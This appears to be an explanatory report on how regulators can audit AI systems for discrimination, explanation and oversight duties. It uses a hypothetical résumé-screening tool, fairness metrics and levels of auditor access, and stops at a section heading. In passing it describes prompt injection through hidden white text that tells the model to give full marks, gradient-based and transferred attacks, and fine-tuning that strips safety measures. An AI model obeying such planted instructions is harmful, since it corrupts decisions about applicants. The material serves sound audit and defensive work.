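# Interpretability, auditing and adversarial testing methods for the regulation of AI systems

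## What regulators have to check, and what can count as evidence

Regulators increasingly have to decide whether an AI system complies with the law. They may need to know, for example, whether hiring software disadvantages women, or whether a bank gave the true reasons when it refused a loan. They rely on audits, which are structured examinations of an AI system against a stated standard. The regulator, an outside party or the firm itself may carry them out. The technical methods for audits come from several research fields and differ a lot in what they can establish.

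A modern AI system's decision rule comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes the rule out, and Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that it may be too complex for people to understand in full. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives this difficulty in understanding AI systems as a reason for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. Its *AI Act* page uses hiring as an example: if nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, it is hard to tell whether an applicant was unfairly disadvantaged.

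A hypothetical large employer receives 200,000 job applications a year and screens them with a tool bought from a software vendor. The vendor built the tool on a large language model (a model trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) that it rents from an AI developer. For each application, the tool sends the model the résumé, the job description and a set of instructions, and the model returns a score from 0 to 100 with two sentences of reasons. Recruiters open only the applications that score 70 or more, so an applicant who scores 64 is rejected without anyone at the company looking at the résumé. Tools of this kind are ordinary, and the Commission's page lists CV-sorting software among the "high-risk" uses of AI, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. Under the act, the vendor is the tool's "provider", the employer is its "deployer", and the AI developer is the provider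 of the underlying model.

### Four kinds of duty

Some duties concern outcomes. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers deliberate exclusion and also neutral rules that burden a protected group without sufficient justification, which US lawyers call disparate impact. EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. For the screening tool, the core evidence is a count of how many applicants from each group scored 70 or more, although what counts as an unlawful gap depends on which definition of fairness the law adopts. The count requires knowing each applicant's group, and European firms often lack that information because data protection law restricts it. The EU loosened the restriction when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)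 reproduces the official text of the new Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

Other duties require explanations. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people who face a significant adverse decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems may demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" from the deployer, along with the main elements of the decision. The rejected applicant must therefore ask the employer, which did not build the tool and probably cannot look inside it. The European consumer organization BEUC campaigned for this right, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision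 making* (2026) sets the practical standard that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A fluent explanation can fail this standard. If the tool's two sentences cite a lack of management experience when the score fell because of a career gap, the applicant will contest the wrong thing. Regulators therefore need evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed.

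Process duties require a firm to document its system and manage the risks. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities what they need to assess it. Under the amendments that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, smaller firms may use a simplified form. These duties are the easiest to enforce because a regulator can check the file without running the system, but a tool with a complete file can still discriminate. The records also matter for every other kind of check. Mittelstadt calls the recording of data as a system operates "traceability", and points out that without the right data nobody can compute an explanation afterwards. If the vendor switches to a newer language model in March and keeps no record of which version produced which score, an auditor who arrives in June cannot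 reconstruct a rejection from January.

Some duties concern how a system behaves under stress, when conditions are unusual or someone is trying to make it fail. The clearest example covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. *Article 55*, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page, requires providers of such models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". In the hiring example, this duty would fall on the AI developer, if its model is powerful enough to qualify, and not on the vendor. But the screening tool can also fail under stress. For example, an applicant might add a line in white text on a white background that instructs the model to award full marks.

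### Three families of method

Auditing by outcomes means comparing what the system does to different people. The auditor can analyze records of real decisions, or submit test inputs that differ in one respect, such as two résumés that are identical except for the name. Neither requires access to the model's internals. Suppose 30% of men and 21% of women score above the employer's threshold. The impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, is then 0.7. The great strength of this method is that it measures something close to what discrimination law is about. But the ratio doesn't show what caused the gap, which might be a penalty for career breaks, a proxy (an input that stands in for a protected trait, such as membership of a women's sports club), or a real difference between the two pools of applicants.

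Interpretability covers methods that explain why a model produces its outputs. In many of them, the auditor fits a much simpler model, perhaps a short decision tree, to reproduce the original model's scores, and then studies the simpler model instead. Mittelstadt argues that such an approximation is best treated as a tool for deriving statements about the original, and that calling it an "explanation" invites confusion. An approximation fitted around one decision holds for only part of the model's behavior, so a rule that fits the scores of accountants may be quite wrong about nurses. Making the approximation simpler or more revealing tends to narrow the range of cases it covers.

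Researchers can also examine a model's weights and activations (the values it computes while processing an input), an approach called mechanistic interpretability. This might in principle show that the tool represents an applicant's sex and uses it, but outsiders cannot yet easily rely on the field's findings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. Lan and colleagues write that the field has no standardized system for auditing its experiments. They list checks that an outsider could ask for, such as running the method on a randomized model to confirm that the supposed finding disappears, or altering the suspected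 component to see whether the behavior changes. Until such checks are routine, a regulator would do better to treat a claim about a model's internals as a lead to investigate than as sufficient grounds for a penalty.

Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system break a rule. For the screening tool, a tester might try hidden instructions, odd file formats or résumés stuffed with phrases from the job advertisement. A failure that others can reproduce proves that the system can break the rule. When a search finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on the tester's skill and effort. To learn how often a failure happens in ordinary use, the auditor has to check records of real decisions.

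### Who carries out the audit

The same test can deserve more or less trust depending on who ran it, who paid and who decided what the auditor could see.

A regulator that does its own testing has fewer conflicts of interest than other testers, but it usually also has the fewest staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36. The unit's remit includes the most advanced models in the world. In Britain, at least 13 regulators have responsibilities related to AI, and several told a parliamentary committee that powers alone would not be enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

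One remedy is in the amended AI Act, which allows the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the act, to appoint independent experts and auditors for the systems it supervises. Because they work for the regulator, they don't risk losing a client when they report harsh findings about the audited firm.

In commercial audits, by contrast, the firm usually picks the auditor, pays the bill and negotiates the scope. An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a firm with something to hide can steer the work toward the parts that will pass. The EU partly addresses this for high-risk systems that fall under the AI Office and need outside assessment before sale. According to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the provider still pays the assessor (a "notified body") directly, but the assessor acts on behalf of the Commission, which can withdraw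 the task immediately if the work is inadequate. This removes much of the provider's leverage over the assessor.

Firms' audits of themselves, including the adversarial testing under Article 55, are the most common source of technical evidence, because firms have the data, the model and the engineers. The value of such an audit to a regulator depends largely on whether the firm documented it well enough for someone else to repeat, and on what happens to a firm that distorts the results. The AI Office can fine companies under its supervision for supplying incorrect or misleading information, which gives them some reason to be candid.

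Which regulator would examine the screening tool depends on who sells it. If the AI developer sold the tool, built on its own model, only the AI Office would have authority over it. Since a separate vendor built the tool on a rented model, national authorities are responsible, and many of them are behind schedule. Citing a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank, the journalist 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also request the documentation that a national market surveillance authority holds, and have that authority obtain more from the vendor or the employer.

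### The law in December 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the main duties. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

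The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. For now, the language model underlying the screening tool is subject to enforceable AI Act duties, but the tool itself is not yet subject to the high-risk requirements. Existing discrimination and data protection law already applies to the tool.

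The postponement matters more than the dates suggest, for two reasons. First, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply will come under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Many hiring tools could be covered or exempt depending on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Second, it is doubtful whether a rejected applicant could rely on the right to an explanation before December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places this right in Chapter IX of the act, whereas the amendments postponed parts of Chapter III. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed part contains the rules that define them.

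The UK has no equivalent statute. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that deploy their systems. In the hiring example, that would be the employer, who knows least about the model. According to the committee's announcement of the report, UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), British regulators also cannot test a system before its release or block the release. The government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, has no statutory power and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee wants an AI bill and a single regulator that can impose sanctions.

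In the United States, rules differ by sector, state and city, so what a regulator can demand to see depends on what the tool decides and where the applicant lives. Title VII covers hiring nationwide. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but no general federal law gives a rejected job applicant the same right. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and New York City requires a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools.

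## Turning a legal duty into a claim that can be tested

A duty such as "do not discriminate" is too general to test directly. Before an audit starts, someone has to turn it into a statement about the system that evidence could show to be false. For the hiring tool, this takes six steps:

1. Name the duty. Here it is the ban on indirect discrimination by sex in recruitment.
2. Say whom the duty protects and whom to compare them with: women and men who applied to this employer in 2026.
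3. Identify the decision. A score below 70 settles the matter, because no recruiter opens the application after that.
4. Choose a property to measure, such as the share of women and of men who score 70 or more within each job category.
5. Set a threshold, for example that the women's share may be at most five percentage points below the men's.
6. State what would refute the claim: a gap in any job category that exceeds the threshold by more than chance could explain.

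After that, the vendor and the regulator can disagree about the law and still agree on whether the tool passed.

A mistake at an early step can make the measurement useless in court. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, describe a case in which the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected figures showing that mostly women worked part time in Berlin, because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany. The same reasoning suggests that figures for a screening tool should cover the employer's own applicants. The auditor also needs to measure the right decision. If the auditor counted final hires instead of the tool's scores, recruiters who favored women among the applications they opened could hide the fact that the tool rejected too many women.

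The threshold is a legal and political judgment that can't be derived from data. Whoever sets it should do so before seeing the results, because a firm that already knows its gap is seven points can easily justify a tolerance of eight.

### Three definitions of fairness and why they conflict

The choice of property has caused the most argument. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the main candidate properties for tools that predict crime, and the definitions also apply to hiring. Let S be an applicant's score, let Y = 1 if the applicant is qualified and Y = 0 if not, and let A and B be two groups.

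- Equal selection rates, or demographic parity: P(S ≥ 70 | A) = P(S ≥ 70 | B). The same share of each group gets through.
- Equal error rates: P(S ≥ 70 | Y = 0, A) = P(S ≥ 70 | Y = 0, B) and P(S < 70 | Y = 1, A) = P(S < 70 | Y = 1, B). The first equation concerns the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of unqualified people who get through. The second concerns the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects.
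- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every score s. A score of 80 means the same chance of being qualified in either group.

Predictive parity requires the share of selected applicants who are qualified, called the positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same in both groups. It is closely related to calibration but considers only the applicants who are selected. A calibrated score can still fail this test, because one group's selected applicants may cluster just above the threshold while those in the other group score much higher.

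Each definition sounds like something a fair tool should satisfy. But a tool generally cannot satisfy them all when the groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who are qualified. The reason is arithmetic. Take a group with base rate p. The tool lets through a fraction 1 − FNR of the qualified people, which is p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each of them, (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people also get through. Dividing by the unqualified share of the group, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's identity:

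FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false-positive rates for those groups must differ, unless it never approves an unqualified person.

In *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, Napolitano (2026) imagines applicants who wear either blue or red shoes, where 50% of the blue group and 20% of the red group are qualified. Suppose 400 people apply from each group, and the tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 for both groups.

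| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 80 |
| Selected | 175 | 70 |
| Selected and qualified | 140 | 56 |
| Selected but unqualified | 35 | 14 |
| False-positive rate | 35/200 = 17.5% | 14/320 = 4.4% |
| Selection rate | 43.8% | 17.5% |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups and finds the same share of the qualified people in each. Yet an unqualified applicant with blue shoes is four times as likely to be selected as one with red shoes, and the selection rates are far apart. If the tool matched the selection rates by picking 175 people from each group, at least 95 of those with red shoes would be unqualified, because that group has only 80 qualified members.

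Chouldechova analyzed a real dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk. The tool's maker replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool that satisfied predictive parity would unavoidably have different error rates for the two groups.

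An auditor choosing between definitions of fairness can consider who is harmed by each kind of mistake. A false positive from COMPAS can deprive someone of their liberty, whereas a false positive in hiring gets an unqualified person an interview. Job applicants are harmed by false negatives, which is a reason to compare false-negative rates in hiring. But an employer rarely learns whether the people it rejected were qualified, and Wachter and colleagues point out that tests based on accuracy are impossible without some ground truth to compare the decisions with. The auditor could pay experts to reread a random sample of rejected résumés, but that is slow and the experts have biases of their own. Selection rates can be compared without judging who was qualified, which probably explains much of their appeal to regulators.

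### When the system predicts the wrong thing

All the definitions that involve Y assume that Y is the right thing to predict. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 study in *Science* that found a serious failure of this assumption. US health systems chose patients for additional care using a commercial algorithm that predicted future health-care costs, not medical need. Because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

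An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs might have found nothing wrong. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want audits to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, and why the predicted quantity is a good stand-in for the social goal.

The hiring tool could have the same defect. Suppose the vendor adjusted its scores to match the choices of past recruiters. Y then means "past recruiters would have picked this person", and a perfectly calibrated score would reproduce whatever prejudices they had. To test the target itself, the auditor needs a separate measure of merit, such as later job performance. But job performance can be measured only for people who were hired, and managers' ratings of it may be biased too.

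### Why EU law sets no fixed number

An auditor in Europe will not find a value for the threshold in the law, even with a sound target and an agreed measure. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) contrasts direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably on grounds of a protected characteristic, and the law excuses it in very few cases. Indirect discrimination comes from neutral rules, such as a minimum height of 1.70 meters for police applicants, which excludes a large majority of women. The defendant can justify such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary.

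Wachter and colleagues reviewed the case law on how large the disadvantage has to be and mostly found phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more". The figures in the cases are hard to turn into a rule. In several cases the court found a presumption of discrimination where women made up between 80% and 89% of the people affected, and one of its advisers thought 60% would probably be too low. The court has also said that a smaller gap can be enough if it persists over a long period.

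The *Seymour-Smith* case of 1999 shows how the choice of figures can change the apparent size of a disparity. A British rule let only people with two years in their job claim unfair dismissal. In the workforce, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, and the court considered the difference too small. But 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women failed the condition, so women were 38% more likely to be excluded. In the same judgment, the court said the best approach was to compare both those who satisfied the rule and those who did not, for each sex. Wachter and colleagues call this the court's "gold standard" and find that the court has often ignored it.

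They regard the law's flexibility as deliberate and largely desirable, because the harm and the history of discrimination differ from case to case, but they also see that it lets developers pick whichever metric makes their system look best. Some judges have made this worse by asking only whether the protected group forms a majority of the people disadvantaged. That test works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees disadvantages all 10 Black employees. It can pass the majority test by disadvantaging 10 white employees as well, because Black employees are then only half of those disadvantaged.

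Wachter and colleagues propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. The auditor groups people by a relevant attribute R, such as the job they applied for. Among people with the same R, A_R is the protected group's share of those who succeeded and D_R is its share of those who did not. A disparity exists where D_R > A_R.

Their example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants but only 35% of female applicants got in. Women had applied more often to the most competitive departments, and no department showed a significant bias against them. In the largest of the six departments with published figures, 82% of women and 62% of men got in. A regulator who looked only at the university-wide rates would have accused the university of a bias against women that its departments did not show.

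The measure gives the size of a gap, and a court decides whether the gap is unlawful. Its weak point is the choice of R. If the employer groups applicants by whether they have taken a career break, the analysis may hide a disadvantage that many women face. Trying every combination of attributes would not solve this, because Wachter and colleagues warn that some gaps would appear by chance. It seems safer for the regulator to choose the attributes before anyone has seen the data.

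Later writers mostly accept that no metric can settle whether a system is lawful. A developer who asks what value a metric must have will usually hear some version of "it depends", as Weerts and colleagues put it. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring systems, points out that a court may find a system discriminatory even though it passed a fairness metric, or accept one that failed because the firm can justify the disadvantage. The paper still recommends metrics for identifying risks.

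*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) argues that scholars have focused too heavily on indirect discrimination, and that some algorithmic bias may count as direct discrimination in the EU. An auditor would then be less concerned with the size of the gap in outcomes than with whether the tool relied on sex, or on something inseparable from it such as pregnancy. The firm could hardly ever justify such reliance. By contrast, according to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), UK law on indirect discrimination does not require a claimant to prove the reason for the disadvantage.

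This suggests using a metric to trigger further questions. In EU cases, once a claimant has produced enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant. A regulator could use its threshold similarly. A firm whose tool crossed it would have to justify the gap, but crossing it would not make the tool unlawful.

### What the draft European standard would settle

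Article 10 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that neither the act nor the July 2026 amendments specify how to measure it. A technical standard, prEN 18283, is supposed to supply much of the method. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC opened it for comment in October 2026. Once the EU has cited a standard of this kind in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a firm that follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

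According to Napolitano, the draft would require providers to work out which groups the system could harm, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, they would pick a metric, explain the choice and set their tolerances before testing begins. They would record all this in a "bias profile" included in the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that no system can optimize every metric at once.

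The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider, since a test has to show that the system is acceptable. Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points and a small test finds a gap of three, with a margin of error of four either way. An auditor who presumes the tool is fair would pass it because the true gap could be zero, but under the draft it should fail because the true gap could be seven. This removes an incentive to test on few people.

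So the standard would set the procedure and leave the provider to choose the metric and the tolerance. According to the official summary on the website of DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the standard covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which suggests that the firm's own specification will help determine what counts as a problem. The standard would require testing of data and outputs but only recommend testing of real-world outcomes. That is a serious gap, because the law judges discrimination largely by its effects on people. Napolitano adds that rejected applicants would have no right to see the bias profile, and that most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves.

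Public comments may not fix these weaknesses soon. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure for AI standards that lets the two bodies skip the final vote after a positive consultation and leave the comments for the next version. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the bodies draft these standards.

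### Checklists and experiments for human oversight

Some duties concern the people who oversee the system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that humans can effectively oversee a high-risk system. They must understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to override or stop it.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether human oversight meets legal requirements. With a checklist, an assessor checks, for example, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. This costs little, but it can confirm that training took place without showing that anyone catches errors. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time, and the assessor measures whether they notice and correct bad outputs. This requires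 people who know how to design such studies, and the findings may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using an empirical test when checklist results are unclear.

The position paper has no experiment of its own, so it does not show how often checklists miss real failures. The hiring example suggests that they could miss many. The employer could truthfully state that its recruiters are trained, can override any score and can switch the tool off. But if an auditor planted 50 excellent résumés with a false score of 40, the recruiters would catch none of them, because they never open applications scored below 70. When a missed error can keep someone from getting a job, a regulator has good reason to ask for this kind of test even if the employer passes the checklist.

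### Explanations and other duties that resist measurement

Duties to explain are even harder to put in testable form. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) examines five laws, proposals and guidelines, including the US rules on credit refusals, and concludes that explanation techniques from machine-learning research are often too complex, uncertain or restricted for policy use. Understaffed regulators struggle to evaluate these techniques. The results rarely support the clear yes-or-no findings that regulation needs, and they cover only a small part of how a system works. O'Shaughnessy still considers the techniques useful to developers, and to regulators whose guidance calls for a range of imperfect evidence instead of a single decisive test.

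One of the five cases shows what can happen when lawmakers don't define their terms. A 2019 bill in Idaho would have banned risk-assessment tools for criminal defendants unless they were "free from bias". A computer scientist told the legislators that definitions of fairness conflict, and another witness asked who would assess the tools and who would pay. The legislators dropped the ban and almost unanimously passed the rest of the bill, which opened the tools' data and documentation to public inspection.

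O'Shaughnessy advises policymakers to say whom an explanation is for and what it should achieve. For a tool that scores résumés, an auditor can test whether applicants who read the tool's reasons can correctly predict which changes to their résumé would raise the score, but can't test a requirement that says only "the tool must be explainable".

For some duties, a number would give a false impression of precision. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a European Commission method for assessing effects on fundamental rights. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and forbids averaging across rights, so a good result on privacy cannot make up for a bad one on discrimination.

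The table below pairs each duty with a property that an auditor could measure in the hiring example and a method for measuring it.

| Duty | Property to measure | Candidate method |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid unjustified disadvantage to a protected group | Gap in selection rates, overall and within each job category | Analysis of real decision records |
| Do not treat anyone worse because of a protected trait | Change in score when only the sign of that trait changes | Matched test inputs, with model internals as a source of leads |
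| Predict something legitimate | Agreement between the score and a separate measure of merit | Review of the design choices, then comparison with outside assessments |
| Give true and useful reasons | Change in score when the cited factor changes; applicants' ability to act on the reasons | Repeated runs with altered inputs; user studies |
| Use suitable data | Each group's share of the data, and errors in the labels | Inspection of the data and its documentation |
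| Keep effective human oversight | Share of planted errors that recruiters correct | Checklist, followed by an experiment |
| Withstand manipulation | Share of attempts, such as hidden instructions, that raise a score | Adversarial testing |
| Keep adequate records | Share of past decisions that an outsider can reproduce | Document review and reruns of a sample |

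## Deciding how much access to demand

Once an auditor knows what to measure, the next decision is how much of the system the auditor may see. Comparing selection rates requires only the employer's records, but looking for where a language model represents an applicant's sex requires access to the model itself. An auditor who asks for too little access may fail to expose a false claim, while asking for too much can lead to months of negotiation and an obligation to protect secrets the audit didn't need.

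In the hiring example, three companies each hold part of the evidence. The employer has the applications, the scores and the recruiters' decisions. The vendor has the code, the logs and the instructions sent to the language model with each résumé. Only the AI developer has the weights, so the vendor could not hand them over.

### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine and change the model's internals. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probability the model gave each possible next word. "De facto white-box" access lets the auditor run any procedure on the model remotely but not copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information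 about how people built and used the system, including code, documents, data and internal test results.

Some of the techniques in the table below use gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one number in the input or the model changed slightly. An auditor can use gradients to improve an attack step by step, but has to guess and check without them.

| Access | What the auditor can reach | Techniques it permits |
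|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets; attacks written by hand; attacks developed on another model and tried on this one; automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as word probabilities | All of the above, plus attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, run remotely | All of the above, plus attacks guided by gradients, attacks on the activations themselves, mechanistic interpretability, and fine-tuning (further training on new examples) |
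| White-box | The whole model | All of the above, plus copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, data, internal test results | Review of the data and development methods; use of the source code; tests aimed at gaps in the firm's own testing |

The last row describes a different kind of access, not a higher level of the same kind. An auditor could have all the weights without knowing what data the developer used, or the reverse.

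Authors also use the labels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, applies "grey-box" to someone who, like the vendor in the hiring example, has the logs and prompts but none of the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts some fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues put it with white-box methods. A reader therefore learns little from an audit report that mentions only "grey-box access". Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what the auditors could see and which methods they used, so a plain list of both would be more useful than a label.

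### Why queries alone fall short

The main argument against relying on black-box access is that a system has too many possible inputs to test them all. Without further assumptions, an auditor cannot use a finite number of queries to prove that a system has no failures. Suppose the screening tool badly misjudges one résumé in 1,000. An auditor who submits 200 randomly chosen résumés has an 82% chance of missing the fault, and would need to submit about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the fault appears only when a résumé mentions one particular charity, random testing may never reveal it.

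Black-box access also prevents the auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. For example, the vendor might have a filter that removes hidden text before the language model reads a résumé. An auditor who can only submit résumés sees the combined result, and can't tell whether the model would resist a hidden instruction if the vendor switched the filter off. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes the same difficulty in tests for dangerous abilities, where safeguards can hide what a model can do. Limits on the number of queries can also leave evaluators with too few results to reach statistical significance.

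White-box access allows stronger attacks. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks on open ones, which researchers then transferred to the closed model. An auditor with access to the closed model's gradients could attack it directly. Black-box and gradient-based methods also tend to find different failures. Black-box methods often produce attacks in ordinary language, while gradient-based methods can produce gibberish-like strings that no human tester would think to type.

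Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. In some experiments, training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. This matters to a regulator if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model or if someone might steal the weights.

Interpretability could in principle support a claim that something is absent, which queries can't do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is good evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics. The same test would rarely clear a hiring tool of using an applicant's sex, because a model that reads the name "Maria" at the top of a résumé almost certainly represents the applicant's sex somewhere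 in its activations. The auditor would still have to find out whether that affected the score.

Outside-the-box access has already helped researchers find hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. Internal test reports can also show that a firm knew about a problem and what it did next.

Casper and colleagues surveyed other people's experiments and did not compare auditors who had different access, so their paper is better evidence about which techniques each level of access permits than about how many more violations an auditor with greater access would find. They also acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

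### Trade secrets, leaks and cost

Companies have resisted deeper access. While lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

Google had a point about performance. A trained model's decision rule is in its weights, so an auditor could read every line of the screening tool's code without learning why an applicant scored 64. But "always" is too strong. If the vendor's code subtracts ten points for a career gap, reading that line is much quicker than inferring the penalty from thousands of test résumés. Auditors can also combine inspection with testing. And the claim concerns only source code, whereas most of the case for white-box access rests on weights,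 activations and gradients.

The risk of leaks is a more serious objection. A leading model's weights are very valuable, and a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection.

The first is remote access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and the auditor sends procedures to run there. In one version, the auditor gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, develops tests on them, and then submits the tests to run on the real ones. Even so, some intermediate results, such as the products of weights and the activations that feed into them, may let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate. Building an interface that is secure and also flexible enough for a rigorous audit was still an open research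 problem when they wrote.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenMined's PySyft software has since run evaluations with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute inside secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a computer chip. This arrangement hides the developer's model from the tester and the tester's questions from the developer. So far it has worked only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

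Another option is a secure room at the developer's premises, where auditors can work with the full model but can't take anything away. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, which hold secrets at least as dangerous as model weights. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which "clean teams" examine a rival's confidential information in isolated "clean rooms" and stay out of decisions where it could give them a conflict of interest. An AI company could also give auditors laptops that it monitors, although auditors would not want the company to watch their tests.

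Legal duties of secrecy back up both arrangements. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest, with penalties for breaches. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors do, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors and those researchers bring what they know.

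Secure rooms and custom interfaces still take staff time on both sides, and the burden would be much heavier for a small vendor than for a large AI developer. That burden seems a better reason than secrecy to limit demands for access.

### What the Commission can demand from model developers

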